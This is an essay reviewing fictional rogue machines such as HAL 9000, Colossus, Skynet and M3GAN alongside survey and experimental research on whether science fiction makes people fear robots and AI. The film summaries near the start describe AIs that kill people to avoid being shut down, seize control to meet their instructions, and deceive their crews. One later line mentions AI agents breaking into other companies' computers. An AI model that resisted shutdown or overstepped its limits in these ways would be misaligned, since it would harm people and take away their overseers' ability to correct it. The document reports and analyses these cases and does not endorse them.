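HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter and kills all but one of the crew. Korać attributes the killings to a conflict between two instructions. HAL's function is to give the crew accurate information, but ground command has ordered it to conceal the purpose of the mission from them. Killing the crew would resolve the conflict because HAL would no longer have anyone to lie to.

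The film only hints at this, in a recorded briefing that plays once HAL is disconnected, and the sequel, *2010*, makes it explicit. In *2001*, the audience sees HAL report a fault that two astronauts cannot find, then read their lips as they discuss whether to disconnect it. HAL may be protecting the mission, itself or both. It shows no sign of wanting the astronauts to suffer, and people on the ground created at least part of the problem by ordering it to keep a secret.

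*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) has no conflict of this kind. The United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer, Colossus, to prevent war, and seals it off so nobody can interfere. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the connection, both computers launch missiles until they get it back. Colossus then announces that it will end war by governing the world and will kill anyone who stands in the way.

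Colossus does very well by its own standard. Nations keeping the peace and a computer enforcing it would both satisfy the instruction to prevent war. The makers wanted the first, but the instruction did not favour it, and the second was easier for Colossus to bring about.

*M3GAN*, released in American cinemas in January 2023, sets this plot in a family home instead of a missile silo. An engineer at a toy company builds a lifelike doll for her orphaned niece and tells it to protect the girl from physical and emotional harm. The doll kills a neighbour's dog, then a bully, then the neighbour. It would not have harmed the bully if he had left the girl alone, so for most of the film this is indifferent harm, with killing as a means of protecting her. When the engineer later tries to shut the doll down, it attacks her too.

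### Machines that will not be switched off

Skynet, the military computer behind the killer robots of *The Terminator* (1984), is probably the best-known example of a machine defending itself. In the film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat", including those on its own side, and decided to exterminate them. The sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), adds that Skynet's operators panicked when it became self-aware and tried to switch it off, and that it responded by firing missiles at Russia so that Russia would fire back.

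Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil*, an essay on robot myths, attributes Skynet's actions to fear and a lack of empathy, like that of people who exterminate rats, rather than to malice. This seems right, though in practice Skynet's victims could not tell its behavior from hatred. Unlike a robot that only guards its power switch, Skynet considers every human a threat, so it would not stop until everyone was dead. It even sends an assassin back in time to kill the mother of its most dangerous enemy.

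In *The Matrix* (1999), the leader of the human rebels says of the war with the machines, "We don't know who struck first, us or them." But he knows that humans darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power.

Other fictional machines are malevolent. The computer in *The Invisible Boy* (1957) intends to wipe out all organic life, even viruses, though nobody has done much to provoke it. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a computer named AM tortures the last five people on Earth because it hates humanity. But AM does have a grievance, because its makers gave it a mind and almost nothing to do with it except wage war.

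Michael Crichton's *Westworld* (1973) gives no cause for the machines' rebellion. The androids in an amusement park begin to malfunction, the failures spread like a disease, and an android gunslinger hunts down the guests. The technicians cannot explain why, and one says that other computers designed some of the androids and nobody knows exactly how they work. *Westworld* is largely about people who sold a machine they did not understand, whereas most of these films are about what a machine might want.

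### Are the robots really us?

Many critics think that stories of robot rebellion are about something other than the causes given in their plots. Psychoanalytic critics see the robots as projections, in Freud's sense of attributing to somebody else a feeling that one cannot accept in oneself. A man who cannot admit his own rage, for example, may come to believe that his neighbour hates him, and then fear the neighbour. On this reading, audiences project human violence, guilt about slavery and the cold efficiency of modern industry onto robots, and then imagine that the robots will attack them.

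*R.U.R.* fits the idea that rebellious robots in fiction stand in for oppressed people. The word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour, and the general manager in the play dreams of an aristocracy served by "millions of mechanical slaves". Radius, one of the robots, says they learned to slaughter from human history. Popular Science goes further and calls the play an allegory about the working class that has nothing to do with robots. The human shape of film robots may also be evidence, since a very intelligent machine that wanted to wipe out humanity would hardly need two-legged soldiers with guns. However, studios also need roles that actors such as Arnold Schwarzenegger can play.

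*Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Tlili, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI itself. Tlili uses monster theory, which Jeffrey Jerome Cohen set out in the 1990s as seven theses about how monsters reflect the societies that imagine them. One thesis is that fear of the monster is really fear of the self. Tlili's examples include people who resist AI because they feel too incompetent to use it, and AI systems that pick up racial and sexual prejudice from human data. Both may be true, but neither is projection, because people who worry that they lack a skill know the worry is about themselves, and the prejudice in a biased system is real.

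Korać instead finds four fears common to the nine films: that people will become redundant, that machines will be morally indifferent, that machines will abuse people emotionally, and that people will lose control of their own minds and bodies. Korać reduces these to one, the fear that machines will not recognise us as human beings with moral worth. This explains HAL and Skynet without assuming that audiences feel guilty. But Korać picked the films because they were dystopian, so they cannot show how common such fears are in robot stories generally. The theory would fit Butler's machines less well, because they look after people rather well.

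The projection reading makes one claim about stories and another about audiences, and the evidence for the first is much stronger. Writers have plainly borrowed from slavery, class conflict and war, and the characters in *R.U.R.* discuss these themes. This does not show that people fear robots because they have disowned their own violence, because a play about servants rising against their masters can also frighten someone who has never felt guilty about servants.

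More stories will not settle the claim about audiences. A defender can say that the vengeful robots stand for our violence and that Colossus, an apparent counterexample because it is neither enraged nor enslaved, stands for our cold rationality. If both raging and passionless robots support the theory, it is hard to think of a robot that would count against it.

Evidence about people would test the theory better. If it is right, those with the most guilt or buried aggression should be the most afraid of robots, and learning about actual machines should do little to change their fear. It would count against the theory if fear mostly followed the facts, rising after a real accident and fading among people who had worked safely beside a robot for a year. Some fears already look too ordinary to need the theory, such as those of the employees in the Finnish researchers' survey who worried about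 unreliable robots and extra work.

Another, more mundane explanation for why so many fictional machines go wrong is that stories need trouble. Asimov set out to write about safe robots, but he still wrote about one that walks in circles instead of fetching selenium, one that hides, and several that run the world. If the first robot had fetched the selenium and returned, there would have been little plot. The need for trouble explains how often machines go wrong better than it explains how they go wrong. A story doesn't need servants to revolt or an army to turn on the people who armed it, and writers had plenty of human examples for those plots.

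## Does science fiction make people more afraid?

Fiction gives people plenty of rebellious machines to think about, but it may not make them any more afraid. Suppose a woman watches *The Terminator* on a Friday night. At least four things could change by Saturday:

- She may think a machine uprising is more likely than she did on Thursday.
- She may feel uneasy around robots, even if her estimate of the danger has not moved.
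- She may be able to picture an uprising in detail, where before she had only a vague idea of one.
- She may borrow the film's words, and start calling her neighbour's robot lawnmower "the Terminator".

These changes can happen separately. People have nightmares about films they consider absurd, and someone who jokes about Skynet at work may not be worried at all. There is fairly good evidence that films influence what people picture and the words they use. The evidence that films make people more afraid, or raise their estimate of the danger, is much weaker, mainly because hardly anyone has run the experiments needed to test this.

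### How likely the danger seems

Researchers who expect films to change beliefs often rely on cultivation theory, which George Gerbner developed in the 1970s to explain the effects of television. According to the theory, long exposure to a medium shapes what its audience believes about the world. Television dramas contain far more violence than most viewers will ever experience, so frequent viewers should overestimate their own chance of being attacked. Researchers call a change in such estimates first-order cultivation, which for robots would mean expecting an uprising. Second-order cultivation is a change in attitudes, such as a general distrust of strangers or, in the case of robots, dislike or dread.

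Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations*, found a link between films and what people expect of robots. They asked 433 people, mostly young and well educated, which of 25 fictional robots they remembered. Participants tended to see nine of these robots as negative, including HAL 9000 and the Terminator. The more of the nine a person remembered, the more they agreed with statements such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans." Agreement was about 0.08 points higher on a five-point scale for each additional robot, so someone who remembered all nine would score roughly 0.7 points higher than someone who remembered none, a noticeable difference. But everything the researchers measured, including contact with real robots and attitudes to technology, together explained less than 6% of the variation in people's answers.

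Remembering menacing robots did not predict general anxiety about humanoid robots, though enthusiasm for technology predicted less anxiety. So a person may expect trouble from robots someday without being nervous about them now. The order of the questions may have inflated the link between these memories and people's expectations of robots, because everyone answered the questions about films first.

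Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, applied both parts of the theory to AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. They examined how exposure to news and to entertainment about AI correlates with people's outlook on the technology, and describe "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways" for the two kinds of media. This is another reason to consider beliefs and feelings separately, but a correlational study cannot show that films changed either.

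### What people feel and what they oppose

*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the research, describes a 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after accounting for demographic differences. The link was moderate. About 26% of all respondents reported moderate or high fear, but that figure includes people who rarely watched science fiction, so it does not measure how much fear films cause.

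Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the same Americans more than once in 2020 to study how their support for AI changed. Watching science fiction did not by itself predict a change. Science fiction viewers who also followed technology news became more supportive, while those who often talked about technology became less so. Brewer and colleagues had predicted the result for news followers, because news coverage at the time presented AI as progress more often than as a danger (55% of stories against 33%). They suspected that people interpret film robots in light of the news. If so, the same films could have a different effect in 2026, when people have been reading about AI agents breaking into another company's computers.

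An earlier experiment by James Bingaman and colleagues fits this idea. They gave people a text that presented AI either as progress or as a Pandora's box, with pictures of either helpful robots or menacing film machines such as Skynet. Support for AI was highest among people who got the hopeful text and friendly pictures, and lowest among those who got the alarming text and menacing pictures. Pintér goes too far in concluding from this that science fiction films could fundamentally affect public acceptance of AI. A still picture beside an argument is very different from a two-hour film, and people's support may have recovered by the following week.

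Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested how films and alarming language affect views about autonomous weapons. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, as they explain in the political science publication Good Authority. A random half read about "killer robots", and the rest read about "autonomous weapons". In a separate random split, half first said which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, which served as a reminder of the films, and then gave their views on the weapons. The other half gave their views first.

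Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on people in general. In an early analysis for the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter reported that most Americans opposed such weapons and nearly 40% strongly opposed them, whichever words she used. But the survey could have missed a small effect. If about half of each group opposed the weapons, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 500 would be about 6 percentage points. So the label may have changed the answers of a few people in every hundred, but it can hardly explain why most people were opposed.

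Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and that reminding them of the films strengthened their opposition. The effect of the reminder is more informative because participants were randomly assigned to receive it. It suggests that thinking about films can change the answers devoted viewers give a few minutes later. It does not show that films created their opposition, and only the most devoted viewers in the sample reacted this way. Pintér adds that people who watched frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than people who watched hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. A general liking for science fiction cannot easily explain that difference, though people still choose which series they watch.

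When Young and Carpenter asked people for their reasons, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical objections to letting a machine decide whom to kill. People do not always know where their opinions come from, but someone could hold these objections without having seen a robot film. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, replying to Carpenter in Duck of Minerva (2016), reported that support rose when he presented autonomous weapons as more necessary. Support apparently depended more on what people expected to gain from the weapons than on what the weapons were called.

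Unlike these experiments, *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, used films. It randomly assigned 56 people to watch either *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his care robot, or a film of similar length with no robots. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what such robots could do, by 1 point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later.

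The film did not detectably change how willing people were to use a care robot. The estimated effect was 0.16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to +0.65, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement or a small decline. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect route, in which people with a clearer idea of the robots felt that the robots fitted better with their principles, and people who felt this were more willing to use one. But the researchers assigned only the films at random, so this part of the result is a correlation like the others.

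Martina Mara and Markus Appel had earlier found that people thought a robot less eerie if they had read a short story about it rather than an informational leaflet. The experiments that come closest to measuring fiction's effect on feelings used friendly stories, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film about a dangerous machine might have had a different effect.

### What people can picture

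In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) separated what people can imagine from what they expect. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or technology. Half the interviews took place in 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. Each student imagined a very bad future and a very good one involving robots and AI, without having to consider whether either was likely. In a separate part of the interview, the students said what they thought would really happen.

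Students easily described bad futures, including wars between humans and robots, machine dictatorships, and people with nothing useful left to do. Many named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third of the students sometimes gave a title instead of a description (one answered, "Like the Matrix!"), assuming the interviewer would know what they meant.

The students described good futures in much less detail. One hoped for better healthcare, better education and more security in every country, but did not describe what living there would be like. Others imagined robots that wash the dishes, or a house that obeys spoken commands. Many of the good futures resembled the present with less housework, while the bad ones showed a completely changed society. Only a few students mentioned a hopeful film. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk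 about, and one explained that there is less potential for drama in a world where everyone is happy.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up unprompted. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

Even so, few students treated the films as forecasts. Two thought science fiction was highly realistic and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most thought it contained some truth but exaggerated it greatly, and they tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had reacted against the films' gloom by becoming more positive about AI. In the later interviews, students relied more on their own experience with chatbots and talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. Some said that using AI had shown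 them how much the films exaggerated, while others thought its rapid progress had made the films look more plausible.

One student said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* were the first things to come to mind, but that on reflection the future would not be like that. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily think of an example. They have time to correct for this in an interview, but usually have only a few seconds to answer a poll question, so some poll answers may reflect the first image that came to mind more than a considered estimate.

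Vicsek and Pinter call the difference between the two kinds of future an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories. Their interviews are good evidence that these students had such a gap, but weaker evidence about its cause. People may find disasters easier to describe than happy outcomes even without films. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions about a technology that filmmakers have mostly ignored, such as new kinds of battery. If people described the bad battery future just as vividly and the good one just as vaguely, films would explain little of the gap.

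### The words people use

Fictional machines also give people a convenient way to talk about real ones. When Karim Nader and colleagues asked Americans to describe AI in one word, 11% referred to a fictional machine such as R2-D2 or HAL 9000, according to Pintér. In the survey by Brewer and colleagues, 11% mentioned science fiction when they described AI in their own words. Sonia Brondi and colleagues asked 422 young Italians what the word "robot" made them think of, and about 15% said "film". These shares are far lower than the 50 out of 60 interviewees in Budapest, probably because people have many more chances to mention a film in an interview of half an hour or more than in a survey answer.

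People can mention science fiction without being afraid, or even having a menacing machine in mind. R2-D2, for example, is one of the best-loved characters in *Star Wars*. Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger held 20 focus groups in Britain about stem cells, genetically modified crops and other new technologies. Participants often brought up science fiction, but frequently as a joke or with irony, and more to illustrate a point than to support it.

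### Why the correlations do not settle it

Most of the evidence that films make people afraid is correlational, and a correlation could appear even if films had no effect. Suppose anxious people are more drawn to films about dangerous machines, so that 40 out of 100 anxious people watch them, compared with 20 out of 100 calm people. Then 40 of the 60 viewers (67%) would be anxious, compared with 60 of the 140 non-viewers (43%), even though the films had made no one anxious.

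Curiosity could do the same, since people who spend a lot of time thinking about AI may both watch more films about it and see more ways for it to go wrong. Horstmann and Krämer's study has a particular problem with memory because it counted the robots that people remembered. Someone who already expects robots to rebel may remember the rebellious ones better. Horstmann and Krämer say that their results do not support conclusions about cause.

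Cultivation researchers met this problem in 1979, when Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald published a study of fear of crime in Toronto. People who watched more television were more afraid, as the theory predicted, but they also tended to live in areas with more crime. Once Doob and Macdonald accounted for the local crime rate, they found no overall link between television and fear.

Pintér describes an experiment in which 128 engineering students watched science fiction films, read an article about humans and robots, and answered questions. Nearly half considered a technological takeover realistic. But the researchers did not report what the students thought beforehand, so the films may have made no difference.

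A better experiment would randomly assign people to watch a film about a menacing machine, a film about a friendly one, or an equally frightening film with no machines in it. The last group is important because any thriller might make people jumpy for an hour. Researchers would use several films of each kind, in case one had an unusual effect, and measure beliefs, feelings, imagination and vocabulary separately, both straight afterwards and some months later. They would also need far more people than Appel and colleagues had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the size one might expect from a single film, each group would need roughly

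2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392 people.

Appel and colleagues had fewer than 30 participants in each group. Even a larger experiment would not fully test cultivation theory, which concerns the effects of years of viewing. A full test would require repeated surveys of the same people, preferably starting in childhood. Pintér notes that such long-term studies are missing.

Across three experiments, *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics, as many had assumed they would. The experiments were about politics in general, so they cannot fill the gap in evidence about robots, but they are a reason to distrust guesses about how a gloomy story will affect people.

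The timing of public concern is a rougher test. The *New York Times* articles that Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied linked AI to science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, probably because of *Terminator 2*. Worries about losing control of AI became more common years later, when that link had weakened. Concern in Pew's polls rose sharply between 2021 and 2023, as chatbots spread. Films may have given people a way to interpret these events, but they do not explain why concern rose when it did.

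### Japan and Astro Boy

If menacing stories make people afraid, people in countries with friendlier stories should be less afraid. Japan is the usual example. *Global AI Ethics* (Hagerty and Rubinov, 2019) summarises the argument that Americans think of the Terminator while Japanese people are more likely to think of Astro Boy, the heroic robot child of a popular manga. *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (Barthelmess and Furbach, 2014) adds that the Japanese foreign ministry made Astro Boy its envoy for safe overseas travel in 2007.

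Tatsuya Nomura, Dag Sverre Syrdal and Kerstin Dautenhahn (2015) found some support for the claim in an online survey, in which British people felt more negative about humanoid robots than Japanese people did. There is also indirect evidence from China, which has little tradition of apocalyptic stories about AI. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Chinese newspapers presented it as a threat less often than American ones did, according to a study by Nathaniel Ming Curran and colleagues that Pintér summarises. However, the study measured newspaper coverage, and Chinese readers may have been more worried than that coverage suggested.

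Other comparisons have found Japanese people no more positive about robots. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people in seven countries about their negative attitudes towards robots. The Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. But about half of the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the Americans surveyed may have been unusually fond of robots.

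Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at an American and a Japanese university, partly with timed sorting tests that measure associations people may not admit to. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans, and both had more pleasant associations with humans. Barthelmess and Furbach, who favour the cultural explanation, suggest that highly educated staff may have been the wrong people to test.

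Hagerty and Rubinov also point out that most Japanese families have been rather unwilling to use robots to care for elderly relatives, because they prefer the human touch. This is evidence against the idea that Japan welcomes robots in every role, but not necessarily evidence of fear, since a family could think a robot perfectly safe and still prefer a human carer.

The studies disagree, and none of them surveyed a random sample of either population. On balance, they do not support a large and general difference between Japan and the West. Even if Japanese people were clearly less afraid, there would be other possible explanations than Astro Boy, and Japanese audiences have also seen *The Terminator*. Barthelmess and Furbach mention Shinto, which attributes spirits to objects as well as living things. The survey by Nomura and colleagues counts somewhat against this explanation, because it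 found no link between people's religious commitment and their acceptance of humanoid robots. Barthelmess and Furbach also mention that industrialisation after the Second World War raised Japanese living standards, whereas Europe's industrial revolution at first made life worse for many workers. The influence could also run the other way, with a public that already liked robots buying stories about nice ones.

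### Presidents and killer robots

A film could greatly affect policy without changing public opinion if a policymaker watched it. On 4 June 1983, Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot to officials at a meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

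In this case the film prompted a question, and officials then found evidence for the answer. The question was about intruders, so the directive was a response to misuse and poor security, not to fear that a computer might act against people by itself.

In 2023 Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. That October he signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden more to worry about, but he also described other influences, including fake images of the president and software that imitates people's voices. The White House was already working on AI policy, so Biden would probably have signed an order without seeing the film.

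Stories like these are easy to overrate, because people remember the film that came before a decision and forget the films that led to none. Reagan, for example, watched hundreds of films as president.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that has sought a treaty against autonomous weapons since 2013, used the language of fiction on purpose. Carpenter interviewed campaign leaders and attended their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). Her conversations suggested that campaigners had chosen the phrase "killer robots" more to interest journalists than to frighten the public, and she thought it had worked.

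Some critics complain that such language exaggerates the danger. In 2013, the lawyer Gregory McNeal accused the campaign's supporters at Human Rights Watch of using "scare tactics" to simplify a complex legal and technical question. Carpenter's survey is fairly good evidence that the language does not scare the public into opposing the weapons, since people opposed them about as much when she used dry military terms. A nearly opposite complaint is harder to dismiss. Films mostly show conscious machines that decide to rebel, which may lead people to overlook a weapon that mistakes a farmer's spade for a rifle. Vicsek and Pinter worry about this too, because their students described distant uprisings more vividly than problems such as biased software. But in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading about catastrophe did not make people less concerned about immediate harms.

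The other complaint is that fiction makes real warnings easy to dismiss. A reader of Carpenter's blog post objected that "killer robots" sounds like something from a comic book, and that people with a stake in the weapons could use this to belittle the issue. Jenny Kitzinger describes a related habit, the "sci-fi alibi", in which scientists blame films for public concern about a technology and can then avoid discussing whether the concern is justified. She also sees a double standard in how scientists often welcome science fiction as an inspiration for experts but treat it as a source of error in everyone else.

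Carpenter's survey counts somewhat against this complaint as well, since the phrase "killer robots" did not noticeably reduce opposition to the weapons. However, an official deciding whether to spend money on a danger may react differently from a member of the public answering a survey. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that a warning may lose credibility because it resembles a film plot, which is consistent with their students' tendency to place such dangers a century or more away. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of officials the same report about an AI system that resisted being switched off, mentioning HAL 9000 in only one version, and seeing which group asked for an investigation.

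## Which features of a machine make people feel threatened?

A machine can unsettle people even when they aren't thinking of a film. Of the features psychologists have studied, an apparent mind has the largest and most reliable effect so far. People feel more uneasy about a machine when they read that it can think and feel. Autonomy, loss of control and a humanlike face also seem to matter, but mostly in particular circumstances.

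In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to two groups and show or describe a robot to them, changing one feature between the groups. Random assignment makes these experiments better evidence of cause than most of the research on films. However, it is hard to change only one feature, because a robot that sounds more autonomous may also sound more disobedient, cleverer or harder to predict.

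### Autonomy

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told others that the robots could only follow commands. Participants who thought the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety (a realistic threat) and to what makes humans distinctive (an identity threat). They were also more opposed to robotics research.

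The description combined autonomy with disobedience. A robot lawnmower that plans its own route is autonomous, but it still stops when its owner presses the stop button. People may have minded only that the robots could ignore an order. The experiment cannot rule this out because no group saw robots that worked alone and always obeyed.

In *Robocalypse?*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) asked 163 German students to imagine living with VIVA, a home robot on wheels about as tall as a schoolchild. In both versions of the story, the student comes home from work wanting to relax, and VIVA does not disobey. The less autonomous VIVA plays music when the student asks for it. The more autonomous VIVA suggests some music and plays it if the student agrees. It also moves around the flat independently and decides for itself when to recharge.

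The students liked the more autonomous robot better, rating it 5.18 on a seven-point scale against 4.76 for the less autonomous one. They trusted the two about equally and listed about as many drawbacks for each. Their feelings about the more autonomous robot were slightly more mixed (4.27 against 3.96). Stapels and Eyssel report this difference as significant, but not after accounting for how comfortable each student was with technology. With about 80 students in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.36 points, which is larger than the difference itself, so chance could explain it.

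This is only weak evidence that people do not mind autonomy as such. The students barely noticed the difference between the two versions of VIVA, rating their autonomy at 4.55 and 4.18. A robot that offers to play music may not be autonomous enough to worry anyone.

The students' own lists of drawbacks are more informative. They mentioned privacy and data security 143 times, and threats such as the "danger of becoming autonomous" only 22 times. Only 43 of the 163 students wanted to live with VIVA, though 121 were willing to meet it in another study. Fear that the robot would turn on them apparently had little to do with why most students did not want it at home.

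### Control in the moment

Autonomy may bother people mainly when it leaves them without a say. In an experiment in Vienna, 92 people watched one of two videos of a worker and a robot arm assembling a mixer. In one, the worker chose the order of the steps and the robot acted on command. In the other, the robot chose the order and told the worker what to do, and the worker could only veto its decisions.

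Viewers rated the robot that gave the orders somewhat worse, at 3.37 against 2.88 on a scale from 1 to 8 where higher is worse. Three other measures of their attitudes showed no clear difference. Viewers also reported how much control they felt they would have in the worker's place. Those who felt they would have little control tended to be more negative about robots the more independence they saw in the robot. This link was weaker or absent among the other viewers.

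The researchers assigned the videos at random, but they did not randomly assign how much control viewers felt. People who already disliked robots may have felt less in control because of that dislike. The viewers also only imagined the work.

*Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019) reports a study in which 125 people met a virtual reality character that they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing their personality. Both their sense of control in the situation and their attitudes about human uniqueness predicted how threatened they felt. People who felt more threatened were more averse to the system, though this too is a correlation.

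If both links are real, two people could dislike the same machine equally and need different kinds of reassurance. Someone who feels a loss of control might be reassured by an off switch. Around 1970, David Glass and Jerome Singer found that people exposed to loud noise coped better afterwards if they had a button to stop it, even though most never pressed it. An off switch would do little for someone who minds that a machine can assess a personality at all.

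### Unpredictability

People also treat machines they cannot predict as if they had minds. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Adam Waytz and colleagues described gadgets to people as either predictable or unpredictable, and people attributed more of a mind to the unpredictable ones. Paying people to predict a machine's behaviour had a similar effect, apparently because it made them want to understand the machine.

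It is not obvious why "I cannot predict it" should lead to "it has intentions of its own". Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner leaves the kitchen half done and stops outside the bedroom door. Its owner might reason like this:

1. She did not expect the machine to do this and knows no rule that explains it.
2. She would like to know what it will do next, if only to avoid tripping over it.
3. She cannot work this out from the software, which she has never seen. But she has spent her life predicting people and pets from what they want, so she tries the same method and concludes that the machine wants to get into the bedroom.
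4. This gives her a prediction, that it will go in if she opens the door.
5. Nobody told it to go there, so the wish seems to be the machine's own.

A person who believes a machine has wishes of its own has a reason to worry, because it might want something she does not. The behavior that led her to believe this could be caused by a smudged sensor.

Explaining behavior in terms of wants and feelings can be reasonable. Gray, Yam and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, recall that researchers once tried to describe chimpanzees without mentioning what the animals wanted or felt, and ended up with lists of actions that made no sense. They also explain that people might see minds too readily because mistaking a rock for a cougar does little harm, while failing to recognize a real cougar can be fatal.

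Waytz and colleagues measured whether people saw a mind in a machine, but they did not measure fear. Many people talk to their cars without fearing them. For unpredictability to produce fear, people would also have to suspect that the machine's intentions were bad, or at least in conflict with their own.

An accident might raise this suspicion. Researchers in Britain told people about accidents and varied what they called the machines involved. People attributed more agency to an "autonomous robot" than to a "machine" in the same kind of accident, and blamed it more. If a home robot knocks someone over, the family's conclusions about its motives could depend on what the manufacturer calls it.

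Surprising skill may have a similar effect to surprising behaviour. Kuster, in *I saw it on YouTube*, showed 160 people four popular videos of Boston Dynamics robots, along with a robot vacuum cleaner. The results suggested that unexpectedly humanlike abilities make people more likely to see a mind in a robot than a humanlike appearance does.

People who find any kind of uncertainty hard to bear may be more afraid of machines. Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *From Locus of Control to Fear*, surveyed 1,849 Arabic-speaking adults, with an average age of 21, in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine. Participants rated their fear of things such as robots that make their own decisions. They also answered questions about their need to prepare for whatever is coming and their tendency to freeze when things are unclear, which are two sides of intolerance of uncertainty.

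People who scored higher on the need to prepare or on freezing were slightly more afraid of robots and AI. The correlations with fear were 0.24 and 0.20 respectively. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in fear associated with each, about 6% and 4%.

The researchers questioned everyone only once, in July 2023, so the survey cannot show whether discomfort with uncertainty came before fear of AI. Discomfort with uncertainty may make people afraid of AI, but months of alarming news about AI may also have made them less comfortable with uncertainty, or generally anxious people may score high on both. The survey also cannot show that the unpredictability of machines frightened people, because the researchers did not vary it. A better test would assign people with high and low tolerance of uncertainty to work with either a predictable or an erratic robot. If intolerance of uncertainty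 matters in the way the survey suggests, people with low tolerance should be much more alarmed than the others by the erratic robot, but not by the predictable one.

### Apparent mind

Psychologists divide the mind that people see in others into two parts. Grundke, Stein and Appel (2024), in *Mind Reading Machines*, describe a study in which participants judged the mental abilities of various people and animals, God and a robot. The answers fell into two groups. One, which psychologists call experience, includes feeling emotions and being conscious. The other, agency, includes planning, memory and self-control. (A robot can be an agent without having agency in this richer sense.)

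Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner used this division in 2012 to find out what makes machines unnerving. In one experiment they described a supercomputer as able to feel, as able to plan and act by itself, or simply as very powerful. People found the feeling computer the most unnerving. *The uncanny of mind in a machine* reports a similar result from four later experiments with robots. A robot that could feel seemed eerier than one that could plan and control itself, which seemed eerier than one that was only a tool.

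Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, kept the machine's appearance constant and changed only what people believed about it. According to Digital Trends, 92 people wore virtual-reality headsets and watched the same scene of two characters making small talk. The researchers told them that either humans or a computer controlled the characters, and that the conversation was either scripted or unscripted. The characters seemed eeriest to people who believed a computer was producing the conversation, including its signs of empathy, by itself. Each of the four groups had only about 23 people, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

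*Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* (Grundke, Appel and Stein, 2024) reports two much larger experiments, with 391 German-speaking participants and 617 Americans. They read about a robot and then rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 to 7. A robot described as able to think and feel scored 3.38 in the German-language experiment, against 1.91 for one without these abilities. The American figures were 3.78 and 2.40.

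These are large differences for psychology, at 0.98 and 0.74 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random reader of the first description would feel more uneasy than a random reader of the second about 76% of the time in the German-language experiment and 70% of the time in the American one. But the average ratings for the thinking, feeling robot were still below 4, the middle of the scale, so on the whole people were not very uneasy about it.

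The two versions of Ellix differed in autonomy as well as in their minds. One could act independently, while the other only followed its programmers' instructions, so autonomy may explain some of the effect. But it cannot explain the results with the supercomputer, where people found the ability to feel more unnerving than the ability to act independently.

People's existing attitudes mattered even more among the Americans. The version of Ellix they read about explained 12% of the variation in their unease, and the attitudes to robots they had reported beforehand explained another 28%. Describing Ellix as having a mind raised unease more among people with fairly negative attitudes to robots (1.63 points) than among people with fairly positive ones (1.10 points).

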